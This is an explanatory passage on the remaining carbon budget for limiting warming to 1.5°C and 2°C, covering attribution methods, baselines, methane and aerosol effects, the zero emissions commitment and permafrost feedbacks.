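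Rogelj and colleagues argue that the limit should also refer to human-induced warming if it is meant to represent the Paris goal. The Paris Agreement doesn't define when the world has reached 1.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 report uses the average over a 20-year period, so that a single hot year doesn't count as reaching the limit. The drawback is a delay of about a decade, because a 20-year period centred on 2024 won't end until about 2034.

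The IPCC has used two substitutes that don't require waiting. Its 2021 report gave human-induced warming as an average over the latest decade. Its 2018 special report gave it for a single year, as the midpoint of a 30-year average that assumes the recent trend will continue. Forster and colleagues update both, giving 1.24°C for 2016–2025 and 1.37°C for 2025. The two figures are consistent because warming at 0.27°C per decade adds about 0.12°C in the four and a half years between the middle of the decade and the middle of 2025, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

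A single year above 1.5°C is still informative. If human-induced warming reaches 1.5°C around 2030, the 20-year period centred on that date will run from about 2021 to 2040 and include 2024. In its briefing for policymakers, the IGCC group expects another year above 1.5°C within the next four years. Once human-induced warming reaches 1.5°C, roughly half of all years should be above that level.

The 2025 temperature is in some ways more informative than the 2024 record. It was 1.39°C above 1850–1900 even though the Pacific was in a weak La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, but the Atlantic was in a warm phase. Given those conditions and the present level of human-induced warming, Forster and colleagues put the chance of such a temperature at about one in four and call 2025 a normal year. The world can therefore now come within about a tenth of a degree of 1.5°C without an El Niño.

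Natural variation largely averages out over a decade. Observed warming for 2016–2025 was 1.26°C, only 0.02°C more than the human-induced figure. That difference still corresponds to about 44 GtCO2, so using the observed value would cut the 1.5°C budget from 130 to about 90 GtCO2.

Temperature trends over a decade are less steady than decadal averages. Observed temperatures rose by 0.37°C per decade over 2010–2019, which began with cool years and ended with warm ones. The human-induced rate for the same decade, calculated with current methods, was 0.26°C. For 2016–2025 the two rates are closer, at 0.30°C and 0.27°C, but Forster and colleagues describe the close match as somewhat coincidental.

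### How scientists separate out the human part

Scientists have to infer how much of the warming is human-induced, a process called attribution, because they cannot observe an Earth without people for comparison. Forster and colleagues average the central results of three methods that the IPCC used in 2021.

The simplest method for estimating human-induced warming is the Global Warming Index. It starts with estimates of how human activity, volcanoes and the sun have each changed the Earth's energy balance over time. A simple climate model converts these histories into two temperature curves, one for human influences and one for natural ones. Researchers then scale the curves so that their sum fits the observed temperature record as closely as possible. The height of the scaled human curve is the estimate of human-induced warming.

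Optimal fingerprinting instead uses complex climate models to simulate the different patterns of warming, or "fingerprints", that greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural influences produce across the globe and over time. Researchers look for the combination of fingerprints that best matches the observations, giving less weight to features that natural fluctuations could easily produce. Averaging out the random weather in the simulations takes many runs of each model, and researchers have fewer than they would like. Forster and colleagues think the remaining variability affects the method's estimates of the warming rate, which are higher than those from the other two methods.

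The third method, kriging for climate change, is named after a statistical technique that geologists developed to estimate ore deposits. Its first guess is the range of warming that complex models simulate. It then uses observations to narrow this range, ruling out simulations that warmed much more or much less than the real world.

The three methods give similar answers for the total, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because all three rely on observed temperatures and an error in the record would affect every result. Two of them also depend on the same family of climate models. The quoted range partly allows for this, because Forster and colleagues take the widest span of the three methods' 5–95% ranges, round it outwards to the nearest tenth of a degree and call the result only *likely*.

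Scientists know total human-caused warming more precisely than the contributions that make it up. For 2016–2025, they attribute 1.52°C of warming to greenhouse gases and 0.28°C of cooling to all other human influences, mainly aerosols, for a net 1.24°C. The *likely* range for greenhouse gases alone is 1.1–2.0°C, almost twice as wide as the range for the total. The errors in the two parts mostly cancel because the total has to match the observed temperature. T_hist depends only on the total, but the split matters for the non-CO2 term.

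Changes in method have also altered the estimate of past warming. In 2018, the special report on 1.5°C relied on the Global Warming Index alone and rounded human-induced warming in 2017 to 1.0°C. With all three methods and current data, Forster and colleagues get 1.12°C for the same year. Precision to a tenth of a degree was acceptable for describing the state of the climate, but in the budget equation a tenth of a degree corresponds to 222 GtCO2, which is more than the entire remaining budget for 1.5°C.

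### The choice of a pre-industrial baseline

Warming to date also depends on the starting point. People were burning coal and clearing forests well before 1850, and Forster and colleagues note that the world probably warmed slightly between 1750 and 1850. The IPCC's 2021 report estimated this warming at about 0.1°C, with a range that included slight cooling.

If the world has warmed by 0.1°C more than the usual figures show, the budget for 1.5°C above the earlier baseline would be about 90 GtCO2 below zero. Someone who takes "pre-industrial" literally, as the wording of the Paris Agreement allows, could conclude that the world has already emitted too much to stay within 1.5°C.

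Measuring warming from 1750 instead of 1850–1900 need not change the budget. Rogelj and colleagues stress that the limit and the warming to date must be measured from the same period. The scientific reports that informed the Paris negotiations measured warming from 1850–1900, so the world they described as 1.5°C warmer would be about 1.6°C warmer than in 1750. Using the earlier baseline therefore raises both the limit and the warming to date by about 0.1°C, which leaves the difference between them, and so the budget, unchanged.

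Keeping the 1.5°C figure but moving the baseline would make the limit stricter. Governments may have good reasons to do that, but it would be a new decision about how much warming to accept, and they couldn't base it on better knowledge of the 18th century alone. Coral reefs and crops respond to the actual temperature, whatever baseline people use.

An earlier baseline also has practical difficulties. Early measurements are scarce, and several large volcanic eruptions, including Tambora in 1815, cooled the early 19th century, so an average over those decades could make the pre-industrial climate look colder than it usually was. Morice (2025), in *An observational record of global gridded near-surface air temperature change*, presents a record of both land and ocean that begins in 1781. Such records can help show how much warming the usual baseline misses, but the limit and the warming must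 still be stated on the same basis.

### Air temperature and sea-surface temperature

Most global temperature records combine the temperature of the air a metre or two above land with the temperature of the water near the ocean surface, which ships and buoys have measured more consistently than the air above it. Climate models can calculate air temperature everywhere, so a study that takes past warming from these blended records and future warming from modelled air temperature mixes two measures.

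Ocean measurements strongly affect the global average because water covers about 71% of the planet. Between 1850–1900 and 2016–2025, the land warmed by 1.81°C and the ocean by 1.03°C, and weighting them by area gives global warming of 1.26°C. If the air over the ocean had warmed by 0.1°C more than the water, global warming would be 0.07°C higher, and none of the 1.5°C budget would remain.

In climate models, the air over the sea warms slightly faster than the water. The four observational datasets in the 2018 special report showed 0.87°C of warming up to 2006–2015, which the report raised to 0.97°C to represent air temperature everywhere. This correction corresponds to about 220 GtCO2. Rogelj and colleagues report that the choice of temperature measure can change estimated warming by around 10% and the budget by more than 400 GtCO2.

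They recommended air temperature throughout, because modellers can calculate it the same way in every model and period. They also pointed out that a blended measure gives a larger budget only by allowing a hotter planet. If air temperature rises faster than the blended measure, the air will already have warmed by more than 1.5°C when the blended measure reaches that limit.

That argument depends on the models being right about the difference. In 2021, the IPCC found that the two measures of long-term warming probably differ by no more than 10%, but that models and direct observations disagreed about which is larger. It therefore used the same central estimate for both. Forster and colleagues use the blended measure. Leaving out the correction is reasonable when even its direction is disputed, but the resulting error could be larger than the 1.5°C budget itself. Records of air temperature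 over the ocean, such as Morice's, could settle the matter.

### Why the budget did not shrink in 2026

In its 2025 edition, the IGCC group estimated that 130 GtCO2 remained for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The world then emitted about 42 GtCO2, but in June 2026 the group again estimated 130 GtCO2. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* explains that estimated human-induced warming rose less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions.

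The equation shows how this can happen. Each year, the reference decade moves forward by one year. E_recent still covers five years of emissions, but 2025 replaces 2020. The CO2 emitted in 2020 should then raise T_hist instead, because the middle of the decade now falls after that year rather than before it. If the estimate of T_hist rises too little, the calculation in effect omits some of those emissions, and the budget comes out larger.

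At a rate of 0.27°C per decade, human-induced warming should rise by about 0.027°C a year. The single-year estimate rose by only 0.01°C, from 1.36°C for 2024 in the previous edition to 1.37°C for 2025. The shortfall of 0.017°C corresponds to about 38 GtCO2, nearly as much as the world emitted in 2025. This is only a rough check, because the equation uses the decade average and rounding either single-year figure could shift the result by 11 GtCO2. But the shortfall is the right size to explain why the budget didn't change.

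Part of the shortfall came from a revision of past temperatures. HadCRUT, one of the main global temperature records, moved from version 5.0.2 to version 5.1.0, and Forster and colleagues report that this slightly lowered their estimate of historical warming. The CO2 emitted in 2025 still warmed the planet. Under the new figures, the budget at the start of 2025 was about 170 GtCO2, not the 130 estimated earlier.

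A revision in the other direction is just as possible. If next year's data raised the estimate of past warming by 0.02°C more than expected, the budget would lose 44 GtCO2 on top of another year's emissions and fall to around 45 GtCO2. Neither change would be strong evidence of whether governments had done better or worse at cutting emissions, and yearly emissions are a better guide to that.

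## Methane, aerosols and other non-CO2 influences

For the 1.5°C limit, the budget equation subtracts 0.10°C for further warming from influences other than CO2. That figure is partly a forecast because it depends on human emissions over the next few decades as well as on how the climate responds.

Forster and colleagues estimate how much each influence had changed the Earth's energy balance by 2025, compared with 1750:

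| Influence | Forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| CO2 | +2.37 |
| Methane | +0.57 |
| Ozone | +0.48 |
| Fluorinated and other halogenated gases | +0.41 |
| Nitrous oxide | +0.23 |
| Aerosols | −0.96 |
| All human influences | +3.10 |

Smaller influences, such as land use and aircraft contrails, roughly cancel out. All non-CO2 influences together add up to 0.73 W/m², less than a quarter of the total, because aerosol cooling offsets more than half of the warming from gases other than CO2. In scenarios that meet the Paris limits, methane warming and aerosol cooling both shrink. The non-CO2 term is largely the difference between these two changes, so a modest error in either can change it a lot.

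### Why methane differs from CO2

Methane stays in the air for only about a decade before chemical reactions break it down. If people emit a steady amount each year, the human-made methane in the air therefore levels off at roughly:

yearly emissions × average lifetime

If people emit 352 million tonnes of methane a year, about the 2020 level, and methane has a lifetime of ten years, the amount in the air from these emissions levels off at 3,520 million tonnes. If people then halved their emissions and kept them there, that amount would fall towards 1,760 million tonnes, with 63% of the drop in the first ten years. Methane's warming would fall too, though more slowly, because the ocean takes time to cool.

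CO2 warming follows the total emitted, so halving CO2 emissions would halve the rate of that warming but would not lower the temperature. *Methane and the Paris Agreement temperature goals* compares CO2 with methane in a typical 1.5°C scenario, in which methane cuts lower the global temperature by 0.1°C between 2020 and 2050, while CO2 raises it by 0.2°C.

A cut in methane emissions brings mostly one-time cooling, with little more to come after emissions settle at the new level. At present rates, CO2 emissions would cancel 0.1°C of cooling in about five years. *Why addressing methane emissions is a non-negotiable part of effective climate policy* (2024) therefore argues that methane cuts cannot make up for inaction on CO2.

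Nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from farming, stays in the air for about a century. Over the few decades that matter for a budget, it builds up much as CO2 does, so a partial cut in emissions slows the warming it causes without reversing it.

### How aerosols hide warming

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide (SO2), which forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Most of the particles leave the air within days or weeks, so their cooling depends almost entirely on current emissions.

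When a coal plant closes after forty years, the CO2 it emitted continues to warm the planet, but the cooling from its sulphur aerosols disappears within weeks, so the temperature rises slightly. Climate scientists call this unmasking, because the aerosols had been hiding part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Keeping the plant open would not avoid the problem for long, because its CO2 would keep accumulating while the cooling from its sulphur stayed the same.

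SO2 emissions from international shipping also fell, from 10.4 to 2.0 million tonnes in a year, when stricter fuel rules took effect in 2020. The world total was about 81 million tonnes in 2019. Forster and colleagues estimate that the decline in sulphur emissions from all sources added around 0.1 W/m² of forcing between 2020 and 2025. They also find that weakening aerosol cooling is the main reason human-induced warming has sped up since the 2000s.

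The amount of warming that aerosols still mask is uncertain, because estimates of aerosol forcing range from −0.40 to −1.58 W/m². Smoke also makes the trend harder to follow. Total human forcing rose by 0.13 W/m² from 2024 to 2025, but 0.11 W/m² of that came from a decline in smoke after two years of severe fires, so the increase is weak evidence about air pollution policy.

### From scenarios to a number

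To estimate future non-CO2 warming, researchers start from scenarios made with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and land use together. Each scenario describes how emissions of CO2, methane, sulphur and other pollutants might change if governments pursued a particular climate policy. The IPCC collected hundreds of them in a database for AR6. Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*, describe how to get from the database to a budget:

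1. Take the scenarios that reach net zero CO2, with their emissions adjusted to match the historical record.
2. Run each scenario through an emulator, once with all human emissions and once with CO2 alone. The difference between the two temperatures is the non-CO2 warming.
3. Subtract the average non-CO2 warming of a recent decade, because the estimate of warming to date already includes it.
4. Record the non-CO2 warming in the year the scenario reaches net zero CO2, along with the scenario's peak total warming.
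5. Plot one against the other, fit a line that leaves half of the scenarios on each side, and read off the value at 1.5°C or 2°C.

Researchers use emulators because running a complex climate model hundreds of times would take too long. The IPCC's 2021 budgets relied on MAGICC. Lamboll and colleagues added FaIR, another emulator tuned to the IPCC's assessment, and averaged the two. They found non-CO2 warming relative to 2010–2019 of 0.13°C in scenarios that peak at 1.5°C, 0.22°C at 2°C and 0.30°C at 2.5°C.

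The non-CO2 term grows with the temperature limit mainly because of how modellers represent policy. They usually apply one carbon price to all greenhouse gases, so a looser limit means a lower price and smaller cuts in methane. Even a high price doesn't bring methane emissions to zero, because the models include few ways to eliminate emissions from farming. Models differ a good deal in how low emissions can go.

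The straight line in the last step is partly a coincidence. Many scenarios use one of five storylines, called shared socioeconomic pathways, about how population, cities and education will develop. Within a single storyline, non-CO2 warming hardly changes while total warming is low, then rises steeply past some threshold. The thresholds differ, and averaging across the storylines gives something close to a line. This line is a fair summary of the database, but an individual future need not follow it. When Lamboll and colleagues fitted a curve instead, the 1.5°C and 2°C budgets changed by less than 7%.

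### Net zero or peak temperature

The IPCC uses the level of non-CO2 warming when CO2 emissions reach net zero. In many scenarios, however, the temperature peaks somewhat earlier, when aerosol cooling has faded but methane cuts have not yet had their full effect. Non-CO2 warming is usually higher at that point. Lamboll and colleagues recommend measuring it at the temperature peak, because the peak determines whether a scenario stays below the limit.

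The change cuts the even-chance budget for 1.5°C by 16%, or 50 GtCO2, and the 2°C budget by 3%, or 32 GtCO2. The 16% is relative to a budget from 2023 of just over 300 GtCO2. The same 50 GtCO2 would be more than a third of the 130 GtCO2 that remains now.

The older method can be defended on the grounds that the extra non-CO2 warming is temporary. A world that emitted the larger budget might exceed 1.5°C by about 0.02°C for some years, then drop back as methane's effect declined. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. If governments mean that warming should never pass 1.5°C, reading the non-CO2 term at the peak fits that aim better.

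### The cuts that the budgets assume

A budget for 1.5°C takes for granted that the world also makes deep cuts in other pollutants. Rogelj and Lamboll (2024), in *Substantial reductions in non-CO2 greenhouse gas emissions reductions implied by IPCC estimates*, worked out how deep. The table gives the median change in emissions between 2020 and 2050:

| Pollutant | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
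| Methane | −51% | −44% | −34% |
| – from farming and land use | −32% | −27% | −21% |
| – from other sources, mainly fossil fuels | −73% | −64% | −51% |
| Nitrous oxide | −22% | −18% | −11% |
| Fluorinated gases | −91% | −75% | −50% |
| Sulphur dioxide | −78% | −73% | −66% |

The sulphur cuts mostly follow from burning less coal and oil, so a government that meets its CO2 targets will make many of them without a separate effort. They are also on course, since Forster and colleagues find that global SO2 emissions have fallen over the past ten years about as fast as in scenarios with strong pollution control.

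Methane emissions are still rising. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 assessment, as summarised in Health Policy Watch's *World falls far short of methane cut targets halfway to 2030 deadline*, projects that they will grow by 5% under current legislation, from 352 million tonnes in 2020 to 369 million in 2030. If countries carried out all the methane plans they had submitted by June 2025, emissions would fall by about 8%. A linear path to the 51% cut would require a 17% fall by 2030, and the Global Methane Pledge, which more than 150 countries have joined, aims for 30%.

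The largest assumed methane cuts are in fossil fuels, where the technology to make them already exists. Oil, gas and coal operations emit 124 million tonnes of methane a year, and the International Energy Agency's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* reports no decline. Existing policies would reduce the energy sector's emissions by 25% by 2035, according to the agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026). A linear path to a 73% cut in 2050 would require a cut of about 36% by 2035.

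Natural methane emissions may also be rising. Forster and colleagues cite an estimate that wetlands released 6–7 million tonnes more methane a year in the 2010s than in the 2000s, mostly because of warming. That increase is only about 2% of human methane emissions, but it offsets some of the cuts in those emissions and isn't included in countries' emission totals.

### The budget without the methane cuts

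Rogelj and Lamboll calculate that holding methane emissions at their 2020 level, rather than making the assumed cuts, would reduce the budget by 431 GtCO2 for 1.5°C, 370 GtCO2 for 1.7°C and 280 GtCO2 for 2°C. For all three limits, each percentage point missing from the methane cut in 2050 costs a little over 8 GtCO2, about ten weeks of the world's CO2 emissions. Applying this to the 2026 budgets gives:

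| Methane emissions in 2050, compared with 2020 | 1.5°C budget (GtCO2) | 1.7°C budget (GtCO2) | 2°C budget (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut as assumed | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| Unchanged | −300 | 130 | 770 |
| 20% higher | −470 | −40 | 600 |

The last row applies the same rule to a 20% increase, roughly the increase expected under current legislation. These figures are rough. Rogelj and Lamboll count the shortfall from 2020, and the warming measured up to 2025 already includes some of its effect, so the table may subtract a little too much.

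Weber, Knutti and Brunner (2026), in *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C*, suggest somewhat larger losses. They varied CO2 and methane independently in FaIR because the two gases rise and fall together in the standard scenarios, which leave out many combinations that governments might choose. They find that without methane cuts the budget for 1.7°C is already gone, whereas the table lists 130 GtCO2 remaining. For 2°C, they estimate that the budget would shrink to about 750 GtCO2 even if the world cut methane just enough to prevent it from causing additional warming.

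For 1.7°C, the two results differ by about 0.06°C of warming, which is small given their different models and pathways. More importantly, in both results a 1.5°C budget above zero depends on cutting methane.

Weber and colleagues also show that the later CO2 emissions reach net zero, the more methane emissions must fall to meet a given temperature limit. To keep peak warming to 1.8°C with net zero CO2 in 2050, the world would have to cut methane by 32%. Delaying net zero to 2060 would add about 210 GtCO2 of emissions, assuming a straight-line decline, and raise the required methane cut to 56%. No methane cut would be large enough to keep peak warming to 1.7°C with net zero in 2060. Their companion article, *Limiting warming by carbon dioxide and methane mitigation in an expanded scenario space*, estimates that under current methane legislation, warming would peak above 2.1°C even if the world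 reached net zero CO2 by 2050.

### How much is physics and how much is policy

Forster and colleagues estimate that non-CO2 emissions could raise or lower the remaining budget by around 200 GtCO2, depending on how well the world cuts them. For 1.5°C, that is enough to eliminate the budget or more than double it. But the range covers only futures in which governments make strong cuts, as Rogelj and Lamboll point out about a similar range from the IPCC. Constant methane emissions would reduce the budget by about twice as much.

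Lamboll and colleagues calculated the 1.5°C budget separately for each combination of model and storyline. Their central estimate from the start of 2023 was 250 GtCO2, but the combinations ranged from 80 to 490 GtCO2. The world has since emitted about 125 GtCO2, so the lowest of these budgets would already be used up. No model or storyline gave consistently high or low results, and switching to the older scenario database changed the 1.5°C budget by less than 1%. These results are good evidence that a few prolific modelling teams have not skewed the average, but much weaker evidence that the real world will resemble it, because the teams designed most of these scenarios to meet climate targets at low cost.

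The physical uncertainty is smaller but still large compared with the budget. Under the same emissions scenarios, uncertainty about how the climate responds to non-CO2 pollutants gives a range of 160 to 280 GtCO2 around the estimate of 250.

Revisions to past data can also change the non-CO2 term. When modellers updated the historical aerosol emissions used to tune MAGICC, the 1.5°C budget fell by more than 100 GtCO2, which is partly why it is smaller than in AR6. The new data implied that aerosols had been offsetting more warming than previously estimated, so reducing aerosol pollution would lead to more warming. The change amounted to only about 0.05°C.

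The published budget of 130 GtCO2 therefore depends on the world also halving methane emissions by 2050 and making the other assumed cuts. Lamboll and colleagues suggest stating budgets for particular non-CO2 pathways, which would let a reader who expects weaker methane policy pick a smaller number. It would also keep readers from mistaking a failure to cut methane for a change in climate science.

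### One budget for every influence

An alternative is to put all the influences into a single budget, which requires converting them into CO2. The usual conversion compares the heat that a tonne of each gas traps over 100 years. It works poorly here because it counts a tonne of methane as 27–30 tonnes of CO2 whether emissions are rising or falling. At the 2024 level of 9.3 GtCO2e a year, thirty years of constant methane emissions would count as about 280 GtCO2e. If emissions instead fell steadily by half over that period, they would still count as about 210 GtCO2e, even though halving methane cools the planet relative to today. Rogelj and Lamboll use a conversion designed to follow temperature. By their figures, constant methane emissions are equivalent to emitting about 156 GtCO2 by 2050, while a 51% cut is equivalent to removing 275 GtCO2.

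In 2021, the group that estimated the TCRE at 0.40°C per 1,000 GtCO2 proposed stating the whole budget in the unit behind that estimate, CO2-forcing-equivalent emissions, or CO2-fe. These are the CO2 emissions that would have the same effect on forcing over time as a given pollutant. The full method runs a model of the carbon cycle backwards, but a simple formula comes close:

CO2-fe (in GtCO2) ≈ 1,000 × (ΔF + 0.003 × F × years)

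ΔF is the change in the pollutant's forcing over the period, in W/m², and F is its average forcing. If aerosol forcing weakens from −0.96 to −0.66 W/m² over 25 years, the change is +0.30 and the average is −0.81, so the result is 1,000 × (0.30 − 0.06), or about 240 GtCO2. Losing less than a third of the aerosol cooling would therefore cause as much warming as emitting nearly twice the remaining 1.5°C budget.

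The group estimated that from 2020 the world could emit between 350 and 1,040 GtCO2-fe before warming reached 1.5°C, including 50 to 300 GtCO2-fe from non-CO2 influences. In one central scenario, declining aerosols accounted for 290 GtCO2-fe and CO2 for 555. Allowing 130 GtCO2-fe for all non-CO2 influences left 545 GtCO2 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. Subtracting the 250 GtCO2 emitted since 2020 gives about 295 GtCO2, more than twice the estimate of Forster and colleagues. A little under half of the difference comes from the group's lower TCRE. The rest comes from its smaller allowance for non-CO2 influences, compared with 222 GtCO2 in the standard calculation.

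The main scientific advantage of this approach is consistency. A planet that responds weakly to CO2 should also respond weakly to methane, but the standard method subtracts the same non-CO2 warming whatever the TCRE. At the low end of the IPCC's TCRE range, 0.27°C per 1,000 GtCO2, subtracting the usual 0.10°C gives a 1.5°C budget of about 370 GtCO2, while scaling the 0.10°C down in proportion to the TCRE gives about 520 GtCO2. At the high end, 0.63°C, scaling it up lowers the budget from about 30 to −30 GtCO2. The central estimate stays the same, but the true range of outcomes is wider than the standard method shows.

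The single budget is harder to use. Rogelj and Lamboll object that it doesn't readily show what governments would have to do about methane. A minister can act on "halve methane by 2050" more easily than on a figure in GtCO2-fe. The single budget would also let an emitter offset CO2 with methane cuts, although the warming from CO2 is practically permanent and the benefit of a methane cut lasts only as long as emissions stay low. Buzan, Terhaar and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Methane Emission Reductions within Stabilized Climate Scenarios*, are wary of fixed exchange rates between the two gases for this reason. Aerosols are even more awkward to include, since a country that cleaned up its air to protect public health would use up some of the budget.

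The group that proposed CO2-fe recommends showing the CO2 and non-CO2 parts on separate axes, even though the unit allows them to be added together. Governments could then see how much each part contributes to warming and set a target for each.

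## Warming after net zero, and what follows when the budget is spent

The zero emissions commitment (ZEC) and the allowance for permafrost and other feedbacks barely change the central estimate of the remaining budget for 1.5°C. The IPCC's best estimate of the ZEC is zero, and the allowance is only 7 GtCO2. Both are very uncertain, though, and the plausible range for the ZEC corresponds to several times the CO2 that remains in the budget.

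### Why the temperature could rise or fall after emissions stop

Warming "in the pipeline" usually means warming that past emissions have already made unavoidable. The planet would warm a lot more if the CO2 concentration stayed at today's level, but keeping it there would require continued emissions. If net emissions fell to zero, the slowly warming ocean would tend to raise the surface temperature, while the falling CO2 concentration would tend to lower it. The zero emissions commitment (ZEC) is the net effect of the two, counting CO2 alone.

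The energy balance relation N = F − λT shows what has to happen for the temperature to stay level. Rearranged, it gives:

T = (F − N) ÷ λ

The temperature doesn't change if the forcing F and the energy imbalance N fall by the same amount. Suppose that CO2 declines from 425 to 400 ppm in the decades after emissions stop. At about 4 W/m² per doubling, the forcing falls by 0.35 W/m². With a climate sensitivity of 3°C, the result depends on how far the imbalance falls over the same period:

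| Fall in forcing (W/m²) | Fall in energy imbalance (W/m²) | Temperature change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.11°C |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.11°C |

A mismatch of 0.15 W/m² is small by the standards of climate science, but it corresponds to 0.11°C, or about 250 GtCO2, which is nearly twice the remaining budget for 1.5°C.

### What the models find

The main evidence on the ZEC comes from ZECMIP, a project in which modelling groups ran the same experiment on 18 climate models. They raised the CO2 concentration by 1% a year until total emissions reached 1,000 GtC, then cut emissions to zero at once and let the concentration change freely. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall et al., 2020) reports that fifty years after emissions stopped, the temperature had changed by between −0.36°C and +0.29°C, depending on the model, with an average of −0.07°C.

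Fifty years isn't always long enough to reveal a model's long-term temperature trend. In one experiment outside the project, emissions stopped after 2°C of warming. The surface cooled for some decades and then warmed again for several centuries.

From this and other evidence, the IPCC assessed the ZEC in AR6 as 0 ± 0.3°C, with low confidence in whether it is positive or negative. At 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, 0.3°C corresponds to 667 GtCO2:

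| ZEC | 1.5°C budget from 2026 (GtCO2) | 2°C budget from 2026 (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3°C | about 800 | about 1,720 |
| 0 | 130 | 1,050 |
| +0.3°C | about −540 | about 380 |

These extremes are probably too wide for the 1.5°C budget, because the IPCC's range applies after 1,000 GtC of emissions. The world had emitted about 720 GtC by the end of 2025, and the remaining budget would bring the total to 755. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, give an approximation that holds for the first few decades after net zero:

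ZEC after H years = total emissions × TCRE × RAZE × H

RAZE, the "rate of adjustment to zero emissions", is the fraction by which CO2-induced warming changes each year once emissions stop. A ZEC of 0.3°C fifty years after 1,000 GtC of emissions implies a RAZE of 0.36% a year. After 755 GtC, the same rate gives 0.23°C of further warming over fifty years, equivalent to the warming from about 500 GtCO2 of emissions.

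The older experiment may also exaggerate the ZEC. Raising the CO2 concentration by 1% a year requires ever larger emissions, so when they stop, much of the CO2 is recent and the climate is still adjusting to it. The emissions also differ from model to model. Sanderson's team instead ran ten climate models with steady emissions of 10 GtC a year, close to the present rate, for a century and then stopped the emissions. The ZEC after fifty years, whether positive or negative, was on average 30% smaller than in the older runs. Reducing the 0.23°C by 30% gives 0.16°C, or about 350 GtCO2.

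That is still well over twice the budget, and the 30% figure is preliminary. Each complex model ran the experiment only once, so natural fluctuations account for some of the differences. In some models, the land also stopped absorbing more carbon as emissions continued. An abrupt stop to emissions is also unrealistic, and the team recommends a further experiment in which emissions decline gradually to zero and stay there.

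### When the cooling comes too late

For a limit that the world is never supposed to exceed, good and bad surprises may not be equally likely, although the symmetrical range suggests they are. Cooling that arrives thirty years after the temperature peaks would not lower the peak, but warming over those thirty years would create a higher one.

The 2023 study that estimated a budget of 250 GtCO2 tested how much this matters by counting only positive values of the ZEC. The even-chance budget for 1.5°C fell by more than a third, the largest effect of any change tested. It had been about 300 GtCO2, so the reduction was at least 100 GtCO2, which is most of what now remains.

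The team considers this an upper bound on the effect. When emissions decline gradually, the climate has time to adjust, so some of the cooling from a negative ZEC can occur before net zero. Sanderson and colleagues found that warming peaked before net zero in some models and after it in others. A budget is therefore too small if it ignores all negative ZEC values and too large if it counts them in full.

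The ZEC is also only part of the temperature change after net zero. In nearly all scenarios, CO2 is the only major greenhouse gas whose emissions reach net zero. Continued emissions of nitrous oxide would add some warming, and falling methane emissions could hide a positive ZEC for a time.

### Feedbacks that the other terms leave out

Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, contains the remains of plants that died thousands of years ago. When it thaws, microbes turn some of this material into CO2 and methane.

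In AR6, the IPCC put the allowance for permafrost and the other missing feedbacks at 26 ± 97 GtCO2 per degree of further warming. That comes to 7 ± 25 GtCO2 for the 1.5°C budget and 20 ± 74 GtCO2 for 2°C. The ranges extend below zero because some feedbacks cool the planet, and a net cooling effect would enlarge the budget.

Besides permafrost, the allowance covers methane from wetlands, changes in atmospheric chemistry, and natural aerosols such as dust, sea salt and the particles that form from plant vapours. The IPCC's central estimate for CO2 from thawing permafrost is about 66 GtCO2 per degree by 2100, two and a half times the total for all these feedbacks. The total therefore depends on cooling feedbacks, especially from natural aerosols, offsetting much of the permafrost carbon, and scientists know little about how strong they are.

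Several lines of newer research suggest that the allowance should be larger. In 2024, researchers who included fire in their land models estimated that fire would reduce the budget by about 25 GtCO2 for 1.5°C and 64 GtCO2 for 2°C. Those figures can't simply be added to the IPCC's allowance, because some of the models behind the TCRE already simulate fire. Some of the warming they cover has also already happened, so its effect on the land is part of the present climate.

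Wetlands are another possible source. If the rise in wetland methane that Forster and colleagues cite happened again by 2050, it would have about the same effect as falling two percentage points short of the assumed methane cut. That would reduce the remaining budget by about 16 GtCO2, more than twice the whole 1.5°C allowance. But wetland emissions vary with rainfall, and one decade's increase is weak evidence of what will happen over the next three decades.

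Permafrost may release carbon faster than models project, because most of them simulate a gradual thaw from the surface down. Ice-rich ground can collapse within a few years and expose deeper layers. But plants that colonise thawed ground take up some of the carbon, and field measurements are too sparse to show the balance across the Arctic.

Even a large correction would affect the 1.5°C budget less than the ZEC does. If the true figure were 130 GtCO2 per degree, five times the IPCC's central estimate, the budget would shrink by another 27 GtCO2 for 1.5°C and 79 GtCO2 for 2°C. The larger concern is that permafrost goes on releasing carbon for centuries after temperatures stabilise, so a long period of high warming would commit the world to emissions that no government controls.

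### What a negative budget means

Once the world has emitted more than the remaining 130 GtCO2, the calculated budget will be negative. Forster and colleagues explain that the world would then be committed to exceeding the limit even if it stopped emitting CO2 at once, and that getting back below it would require net CO2 removal. For low limits and high probabilities of staying below them, the budget is already negative if they include the uncertainty in the ZEC, the feedbacks and non-CO2 warming.

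If a tonne removed cools the planet as much as a tonne emitted warms it, lowering the temperature by 0.1°C takes about 222 GtCO2 of net removal, more than five years of current emissions. Spread over fifty years, that is 4.4 GtCO2 a year. If farming, aviation and other sources still emitted 3 GtCO2 a year, people would have to remove 7.4 GtCO2 a year, because 3 GtCO2 of the removal would only offset those emissions.

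Removing 222 GtCO2 would lower the amount in the air by much less than 222 GtCO2. The ocean and land absorbed about half of past emissions, and as the concentration falls they absorb less or release some of what they hold. The symmetry between emissions and removals still holds, because the same exchange roughly halved the amount that the original emissions added to the air.

### Where the symmetry fails

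Forster and colleagues cite Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues (2021) as evidence that the symmetry weakens for large removals. Zickfeld and colleagues compared adding and removing equal amounts of CO2 in a climate model. An emission raised the CO2 concentration by more than an equal removal lowered it, and the gap grew with the amount added or removed.

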